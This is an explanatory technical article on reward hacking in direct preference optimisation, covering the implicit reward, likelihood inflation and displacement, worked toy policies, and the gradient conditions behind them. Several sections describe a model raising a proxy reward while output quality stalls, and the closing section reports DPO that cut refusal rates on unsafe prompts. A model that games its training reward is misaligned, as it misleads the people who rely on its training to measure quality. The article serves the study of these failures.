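# Reward hacking on preferred responses in direct preference optimisation: inflated likelihood and the proposed remedies

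## What DPO trains and what its implicit reward measures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO minimises a loss using ordinary training software, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers of open models adopted it within months. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. He adds that such methods remain widely used, although they come out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in direct comparisons.

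DPO scores a response by how much more probable it has become since training began. A response can become more probable for reasons that have little to do with its quality, and the derivation of DPO explains why the loss does not always detect this.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Each prompt in the training data comes with a chosen response and a rejected one. People can do the choosing, but in most popular datasets a strong language model now rates the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented model families, the developers took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Each pair shows which response was preferred, but not why or by how much.

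Both RLHF and DPO turn these comparisons into numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

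Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1.

Classical RLHF first trains a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over the pairs. Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy, which is the language model in training seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses, generates text; the reward model scores it; and each update makes high-scoring text more probable. Since the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, the objective also charges the policy for drifting away from where it started:

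maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the responses the policy generates, and the positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

This objective has an exact solution. The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so it can join the reward under one expectation, E[ r − β log(π / π_ref) ]. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the problem into minimising the average of

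log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] )

If the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The bracket does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the normaliser:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

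It depends on the prompt and the reward and not on the policy, so bringing it in does not change which policy is best. That policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Nobody can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. DPO gets round the obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

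r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The term β log Z(x) occurs in the reward of the chosen response and in that of the rejected one, since both answer the same prompt, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability of preference that involves only the two language models. DPO replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training and minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

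loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

The *implicit reward* of a response is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The *margin* is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. DPO therefore still models reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the log-ratio between policy and reference replaces the separate reward model, and that it still depends on the coverage of the preference data.

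Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero. For each pair, the update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, scaled by a weight of σ(−margin). Every pair therefore starts with a weight of 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. The weight is about 0.02 at a margin of 4 and about 0.98 at a margin of −4. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further. IPO, a later variant, sets a finite target instead.

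The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The sample code in Lambert's book also computes the two rewards separately, but only for logging, according to a comment in the code.

### Reading the implicit reward

The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. A clear answer and a string of gibberish both start at zero, however different their probabilities, and each gains reward only by becoming more probable. Quality is not part of the definition. The link to quality comes from the derivation, which assumes that the policy is exactly the optimum of the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

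A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the response tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. Log-probabilities that use the natural logarithm are measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

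If a 100-token response gains 10 nats of log-probability during training and β is 0.1, its implicit reward is 1. The whole response has become about 22,000 times more probable, but a typical token has become only about 10% more probable. Small increases across many tokens add up to a large reward, whatever caused them.

Since the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, it can also be read token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) did this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards of the erroneous tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens stayed similar. Training with DPO can evidently teach a model something about which words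 matter from labels on whole responses, but a few example summaries don't show how often this happens. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of token rewards during training and found that their ranking moved steadily closer to the final one, though the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end.

A larger β lets the policy stay closer to the reference model while fitting the same preferences, because the same change in probability produces a larger reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that holds 88% of the time requires a reward margin of 2. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios have to differ by 20 nats to produce that margin; with β at 0.5, a difference of 4 nats is enough.

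However, the restraint is less direct than in RLHF, where the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy currently generates. The DPO loss contains no such term. β acts only through the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair, so the loss for that pair does not change if the policy drifts from the reference model on other text.

*Direct Preference Optimization* recommends using the supervised fine-tuned model that generated the pairs as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, the paper recommends training a substitute on the chosen responses alone, so that the reference is as close as possible to the source of the data.

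### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to both rewards did not change the Bradley–Terry probability, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves a general version of this result. The paper calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. It proves that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt does not change the differences between their rewards, so the optimal policy stays the same.

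*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at any sample size, comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The scale of the reward, however, affects the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies.

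DPO must use one particular member of each family of equivalent rewards, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. The theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, every family contains a reward of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is the member with Z(x) = 1. In theory, then, DPO loses no generality by using a language model as its reward model.

The theorem concerns what some policy could express, but a real network with a limited number of parameters may not be able to represent the policy that matches the true reward. The title of Aditya Gopalan's talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, refers to this problem. An estimator is misspecified when the right answer lies outside the set of answers it can produce.

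Even for a perfectly flexible network, a training pair shows only how probability should be divided between its two responses, not how much they should have together. The equivalence concerns a constant added to the reward of *every* response to a prompt, whereas a pair contains only two. Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both rise by 5 nats. The margin and the loss stay the same, as they would if a constant were added to the reward, but the policy changes. Its probabilities must still sum to one, so the gain comes from the unseen responses, those that appear in no training pair. If both log-probabilities fall by 5 nats, the unseen responses gain the lost probability. In practice, the pair's total probability depends on how an update for one piece of text spreads through the network's shared parameters to other text.

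The rewards of individual tokens are underdetermined in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that one can assign an arbitrary value to every context, then add to each token's reward the value of the context after it and subtract the value of the context before it, without changing the preferences or the optimal policy. When the rewards are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only a term for the prompt, which both responses share.

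### Reward hacking without a separate reward model

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking in the usual way, as a policy increasing a learned proxy reward while the quantity the proxy is meant to measure stays flat or gets worse. Length is the standard example. Many judges prefer longer answers, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then increases its reward by padding its answers.

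DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In 2023, some readers of the new method expected this to eliminate reward hacking, while others guessed that the hacking had only moved from an explicit reward to an implicit one. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while output quality stalls or falls, would show up in DPO.

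Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for methods like DPO, but they still found its usual symptoms. Output quality fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, often before training had completed one pass through the dataset.

The definition is circular because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the usual account of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in a reward model, does not carry over. The implicit reward can still be compared with the quality of the text, so Lamparth and colleagues treat it as the proxy. Reward hacking in DPO is then a rise in implicit reward on the training responses, or in the margin between them, without a matching improvement in what the policy generates.

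Reward hacking in DPO is hard to distinguish from overfitting on a fixed set of preference pairs. But the implicit reward can also fail when a search procedure optimises against it, as an explicit reward model does. *From r to Q* shows that searching for the most probable continuation under a DPO policy amounts to searching for high reward under the original objective. The researchers ran beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once, on 256 held-out Reddit prompts. Keeping five candidates improved the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer text. Wide beam search can also degrade the output of language models that were never trained with DPO, so this result only suggests that the implicit reward failed under search.

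Training with the DPO loss can change the likelihood of the chosen response in two opposite ways. *Likelihood inflation* is a rise that other text in the same context shares and that does not reflect better quality. *Likelihood displacement* is a fall that happens while the DPO loss improves. Lambert describes this fall as common, with the likelihood of the rejected response falling further, and some training recipes add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to raise the likelihood of the chosen response again. The terminology is inconsistent. Lambert uses "preference displacement" in his book and "likelihood displacement" in *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course. *ECHO* (2026) uses "common-mode hidden offsets", after the engineering term for a signal common to two lines, and calls the result of these offsets "vocabulary collapse".

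## A worked example: three policies with the same DPO loss

In this example, a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The training data contain one preference pair for it, in which a judge chose A over B. C and D appear in no pair. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.10 each, and C and D 0.40 each. With β set to 1, the implicit reward of a response is the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

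Here are three policies that training on this pair could produce:

| | Reference | Intended | Inflated | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (chosen) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Probability of B (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Probability of C (unseen) | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.4875 |
| Probability of D (unseen) | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.4875 |
| Implicit reward of A | 0 | 0.69 | 1.79 | −1.61 |
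| Implicit reward of B | 0 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −3.00 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

In the intended policy, A doubles in probability, B halves, and C and D hardly change. In the inflated policy, A becomes six times as probable, but B, the rejected response, gains too, and C and D lose more than two thirds of their probability. In the displaced policy, A and B lose nearly all their probability to the unseen responses.

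All three policies make A four times as probable as B. The reference model gave the two equal probabilities, so the margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin gives A an 80% chance of winning the comparison, so the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.223.

### Only the ratio counts

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) write the loss for such a pair as log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. For a fixed β, the loss depends only on the ratio b/a, so scaling both probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the intended policy's a and b by 3 gives the inflated policy and raises both log-probabilities by 1.10 nats. Dividing them by 10 gives the displaced policy and lowers both log-probabilities by 2.30 nats.

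These three policies belong to a continuous family. Any policy that makes A four times as probable as B has a loss of 0.223, whether A's probability is just above zero or 0.80, where A and B account for all the probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this freedom "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to DPO's use of a simplified regulariser. The complete regulariser would remove the freedom, but computing it requires going through every possible response. Training on ranked lists instead of pairs does not help by itself. *ECHO* points out that list losses also depend only on differences between scores.

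The next update also has the same weight, σ(−margin) = 0.2, for all three policies, so it doesn't move an inflated policy back towards the intended one.

### If C was the best response

Suppose a careful judge scores B and D at 0, A at 1 and C at 2. The reference model then averages 0.90 points per response. The intended policy averages 0.95, but the inflated policy averages 0.85, which is worse than the model before training. The inflated policy gives the best answer, C, one time in eight, whereas the reference model gives it two times in five. Of the three policies, the inflated one has the highest implicit reward on the chosen response and the lowest output quality. This is reward hacking in the sense that applies to DPO.

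The displaced policy has the highest average, 0.995 points, because C received much of the probability that A and B lost and happens to be worth 2. If C were worth 0, the displaced policy would average 0.02 points, the intended one 0.20 and the inflated one 0.60, so the order would reverse. The preference pair is compatible with either value of C.

A fall in the chosen response's likelihood can even be correct. We assume that one point of quality equals a reward of ln 4, which fits the 80% preference for A over B. When C is worth 2 points, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective puts 0.877 on C, 0.055 on A and 0.014 on B. A loses almost half its probability because C is better. This policy also has a margin of ln 4 and a loss of 0.223.

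None of this affects the loss, because the loss does not include C's probability. Each policy still assigns C an implicit reward, so we can calculate how often it predicts A would beat C, even though no judge compared the two. The prediction is 68% for the intended policy, 95% for the inflated policy and 14% for the displaced policy, so a single label comparing A with C would distinguish the three.

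The KL penalty in the RLHF objective would also distinguish the three policies, because it covers C and D as well. The divergence from the reference model is 0.06 nats for the intended policy, 0.15 for the displaced one and 0.85 for the inflated one.

C could also lose its probability more directly. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a good response that appears only a few times in the data and so may be labelled "rejected" by chance. At a reward gap of 1, the worse response wins about 27% of comparisons. They construct a problem with three responses in which training starts from the best available policy, and prove that DPO makes that policy worse by more than 0.1, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. A misleading label pushes the good response down in their case, whereas C loses its probability in the four-response example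 even though the only label is correct.

### Published examples of displacement

Most published toy examples show probability moving from the training pair to responses that were not compared. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three responses and train on one comparison between the first two. Both lose probability, and the third gains it although it was not in the data. They attribute this to the normaliser Z(x) cancelling out of the loss, which removes any incentive to keep the pair's total probability constant.

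Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the reference model splits its probability between two responses and gives the third none. A policy with 0.1 on the chosen response, 0 on the rejected one and 0.9 on the third has the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, could never produce that policy, because the KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has none under the reference model. The example depends heavily on that zero, and language models seldom give a response a probability of exactly zero. But they also trained small networks on a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight responses, which needed no such zero, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23.

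Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then reaches its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has any nonzero probability. The policy can therefore place nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but does not change where the minimum lies.

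Training does not necessarily find such solutions. If each response in the four-response example has its own adjustable score, the gradient raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's and D's unchanged. When the margin reaches ln 4, the probabilities are 0.19 for A, 0.05 for B, and 0.38 each for C and D, very close to the intended policy. Further training moves A's probability towards 1, not 0. A real network cannot adjust each response's score separately, so an update for A also changes the scores of B, C and D, by amounts that depend on the text and the model.

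Cho's short blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, argues that minimising the loss gives no reason for a response in the dataset to be much more probable than an arbitrary other sequence. In the displaced policy, the arbitrary sequence C is more probable than the chosen response. In the inflated policy, the chosen response is far more probable than C, but not because of any evidence about C.

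### Ten nats from 200 tokens

So far we have treated each of the four responses as a single block, but the implicit reward of a real response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the log-probability of every token in a 200-token chosen response rises by 0.05 nats. A token with a probability of 0.60 would move to about 0.63, a change that a reader of the model's output would have trouble noticing, but the whole response would gain 10 nats. If the rejected response's log-probability doesn't change and β is 0.1, the margin grows by 1.

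Now suppose the judge chose this response because it gave the right year for some event. Raising the probability of that one token from 0.5 to 0.9, a large improvement in what the model knows, adds 0.59 nats. The small rises on the other 199 tokens add 9.95 nats. DPO's loss depends on the total, so a gain of 10 nats lowers it by the same amount even if the gain comes from commas and stock phrases.

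*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a rough measurement of how much of a typical response is unrelated to the preference. The experiment reduced responses from the HH dialogue dataset to their most frequent tokens and scored them with a frozen reward model. The scores agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely above chance, and the average reward margin was 0.09. On the full responses, agreement was 67.8% and the margin 1.90. With only the frequent tokens removed, they were 61.4% and 0.97. A reward model isn't built to read incomplete text, so these figures probably understate what common words contribute in a full sentence. Still, they suggest that a rise in likelihood spread evenly over all tokens falls largely on ones that carry little of the preference.

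The change in the margin depends on the lengths of the two responses. If the rejected response also has 200 tokens, and each of those gains 0.05 nats too, the two totals cancel and the margin doesn't change. But if the rejected response has only 100 tokens, it gains 5 nats against the chosen response's 10, so the margin widens by 5β even though the rise is uniform and doesn't distinguish good text from bad. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) writes the margin as a difference between two token sums and concludes that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is much longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. Likewise, in displacement, a uniform fall widens the margin whenever the rejected response is longer.

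*SimPO* (2024), a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, addresses a related problem. Longer texts have lower total log-probabilities, so if responses are scored by raw totals, training has to inflate long chosen responses before they can outrank short rejected ones. DPO removes this initial handicap by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, so length matters only through what changes during training. Both *SimPO* and *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model whose developers modified DPO, replace the sum with an average per token. The rise of 0.05 nats then counts as 0.05 whatever the length. Averaging does not close the original gap, though, because adding the same amount to both averages still leaves the margin unchanged.

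There is some evidence that the implicit reward depends partly on length in practice. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that length accounted for 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward on answers that the trained policies generated themselves. It found little or no correlation between the two on responses like those in the training data, so a check on held-out pairs would have missed the effect.

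A large change in a response's log-likelihood can come mostly from one token. When Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens shifted by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically lost around 10. A drop of 10 nats cancels 200 rises of 0.05 nats each. Training logs usually report the likelihood of the whole response, which does not show whether a change came from one token or many.

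### Across responses and along one response

Inflation *across* responses means that the likelihoods of several responses to a prompt rise together, as those of A and B do in the inflated policy. Their common rise cancels in the margin, so it does not change the loss. Inflation *along* a response means that the likelihoods of many of its tokens rise together, including tokens unrelated to why the judge chose it. If the rejected response does not rise equally, this rise stays in the margin and lowers the loss.

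The two also need different checks. Inflation across responses shows up in whether other sampled responses to the same prompt gained or lost likelihood, which the chosen response's gain alone cannot show. Inflation along a response shows up in whether the token-by-token gains fall on the words that made the response preferred. The two often occur together, because a model that has learned to assign a higher likelihood to a stock phrase will do so in any response that contains it, chosen, rejected or otherwise.

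### What normalisation rules out

Not everything can be inflated at once. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever A and B gain, C and D must lose. Rafailov and colleagues give the general form in *From r to Q*. If one draws responses from the reference model and averages their log-ratios, the result is

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π )

This average can never be positive, because the ratio π/π_ref averages 1 under the reference model and the mean of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the mean, which here is log 1 = 0. The average is −0.05 nats for the intended policy, −0.30 for the displaced one and −0.71 for the inflated one. The inflated policy, which raises the probability of both trained responses, has the lowest average because C and D make up 80% of what the reference model produces.

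The limit applies only to fresh samples from the reference model. It does not cover the two responses in the training pair, whose log-ratios in the inflated policy average +1.10 nats, or responses from other sources. For responses drawn from another source q, the average log-ratio equals KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π), which is positive whenever training has brought the policy closer to q. Many preference datasets contain responses written by other models, and in those datasets both chosen and rejected responses can gain likelihood on average.

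The example also makes the limit look tighter than it is for a single real response. A started at 0.10 and could at most become ten times as probable. A real 200-token response whose tokens average −0.6 nats starts at a log-probability of −120 nats. After gaining 10 nats it is at −110, which is still a tiny probability, and all other responses together have lost almost none of theirs. For C to lose two thirds of its probability, many responses that resemble A must also become more probable. The four letters are therefore more realistically read as four families of similar responses.

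A rise spreads that far through tokens that many responses share. At every position in a response, the probabilities of all possible next tokens also sum to one. Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt open with "Certainly", as the chosen response does, and training lifts that share to 90%. The share of answers that open differently falls from 50% to 10%. Those answers, good and bad, become five times less probable on average, even though none of them was in a training pair.

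## When preferred responses gain likelihood and when they lose it

Whether a chosen response gains or loses likelihood depends on how the network's shared parameters link it to the rejected one. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) worked out how a single update changes the likelihood of each response.

### How one update moves both responses

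Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let g_r be the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. For a small step,

change in log π(y_c|x) ≈ C · ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r )

change in log π(y_r|x) ≈ C · ( g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

where C is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight, σ(−margin). The squared norm ‖g_c‖² is the effect on the chosen response of pushing that response up. The inner product g_c·g_r is the side effect of the same push on the rejected response, and it is large when the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

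Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. A small step therefore widens the margin whatever happens to the two responses separately. Here are three made-up cases with the same inner product and the same gain in margin:

| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c·g_r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | +2C | −2C | +4C |
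| 14 | 6 | 8 | +6C | +2C | +4C |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | −2C | −6C | +4C |

A small DPO step on a single preference pair raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one when the inner product of their log-likelihood gradients is smaller than both squared gradient norms. When the inner product lies between the squared norms, both likelihoods rise if the chosen response has the larger gradient norm and fall if the rejected one does. The inner product can never exceed both squared norms, so such a step cannot lower the chosen response's likelihood while raising the rejected one's.

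The likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses rise or fall together more easily when the angle between their gradients is small. When Yuan and colleagues trained two models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the cosine of this angle was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.85, both likelihoods move in the same direction once one gradient is about 18% longer than the other.

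In Mistral 7B, the log-probabilities of the chosen summaries and of those the judges had rejected both rose on held-out data, especially towards the end of training. In Llama-3 8B, both fell. Both were instruction-tuned models, trained with β at 0.1 for one pass through the data. The curves alone cannot show whether Mistral's own summaries improved. A rise in both log-probabilities seems to be the less common outcome, because the researchers often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, and they describe DPO as tending to lower the likelihood of both responses.

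The direction can also change during a run, so the reported effect of DPO on the chosen responses can depend on when training stops. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the same condition for probabilities instead of log-probabilities and tracked it in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen responses slowly gained likelihood at first and then lost it, while the rejected responses lost likelihood throughout. The quantity ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r was positive at the start and later became negative, as the equations require.

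### Shared words pull the responses together

Responses to the same prompt tend to share much of their text, which accounts for a good part of the overlap between their gradients. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of this shared text on GPT-2 small, which they first fine-tuned to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response gave the opposite one. When the responses were only the words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one gained likelihood and the rejected one lost it. When both labels were followed by the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response lost likelihood, and lost more when the shared ending was longer.

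The gradients of individual tokens fit this pattern. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for identical words were similar and sometimes almost parallel. For two responses that differ in one word, the researchers calculate that the words before the difference keep the same probability, the differing word in the chosen response becomes more likely, and the words after it become less likely. The last result assumes that the shared ending is at least as probable after the chosen word as after the rejected one.

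In these runs, however, the measured gradients met the condition for the responses to separate even when the chosen response's likelihood fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too inaccurate. The equations therefore explain the general tendency better than they predict a particular run.

A response's likelihood also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on an isolated pair raised the likelihood of the chosen response and of others with similar meanings. With many pairs, updates for one prompt affected related responses to other prompts, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement.

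### Fine-tuning before DPO

Before DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. Rafailov and colleagues compared training with and without this stage in *From r to Q*, again using Pythia 2.8B and the Reddit summaries. With SFT first, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew. Without it, the rewards of the chosen summaries stayed above zero, and the average reward across chosen and rejected summaries showed little trend.

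They explain this by noting that the average log-ratio on samples from the reference model cannot be positive. In the common recipe, the SFT data are the chosen responses themselves, so the reference model generates text much like them, and the average reward of the chosen responses has to fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. Without SFT, the chosen responses come from a source that the reference model does not yet imitate well. If the KL divergence from that source is 30 nats to the reference model and 25 nats to the policy after DPO, the chosen responses gain 5 nats of log-likelihood on average. If SFT had already brought the divergence to zero, they could not gain any.

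The argument is exact only if the reference model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses perfectly, which no real model does. It also has exceptions. Llama-3 8B lost likelihood on the chosen summaries without first being fine-tuned on them, and later experiments found displacement in base models that had no SFT at all. Still, longer SFT seems to make the decline during DPO worse, as Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

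Gradient sizes probably contribute to this. When a model predicts a token with near certainty, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores is small. SFT on the chosen responses would therefore shrink g_c more than g_r, the condition under which both responses lose likelihood.

### Displacement with one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

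Earlier explanations for the fall in preferred responses' probability blamed long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and gave each prompt a chosen and a rejected answer, both one token long. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen answers for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single prompt in each run. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

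| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The largest fall in the preferred response's probability, in the last row, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word in lower case. The falls in the other rows were smaller, but some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. The size of a fall is therefore a poor indicator of how harmful it is. Razin and colleagues saw similar results in base models without SFT, and when they used the IPO loss instead of DPO.

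These results seem to contradict a proof by Yuan and colleagues that single-token responses separate as intended, but that proof assumes that DPO trains only the last layer and that the model initially gives equal probability to a set of candidate tokens. Razin and colleagues also let training change the hidden state, the vector that the network computes from the context. The last layer has a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the hidden state and this vector. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

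A made-up example in two dimensions shows how "Yes" can gain likelihood. The first coordinate represents negation and the second emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, −1), which points slightly away from negation. A unit step along this difference changes the score of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −1.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. The score of "No" therefore rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but falls relative to "Yes". The subtraction largely cancels the negation that "No" and "Never" share, so the update does little to preserve it.

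### Similar pairs and lost refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for the same failure in safety training. They wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Because refusals were already common, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

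DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly. The data contained only unsafe prompts and the sole aim was to refuse them, so the models were not trading safety for helpfulness. When both responses in a pair were refusals, each update favoured one wording over the other, and probability moved from refusals to compliance, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes".

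To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden states, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose likelihood. The score has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, but uses hidden states instead of gradients. In their condition, g_c·g_r − ‖g_c‖² is positive exactly when a small step lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. The full theory gives every product of two hidden states its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one, so the score can be computed in a single pass over the data without training.

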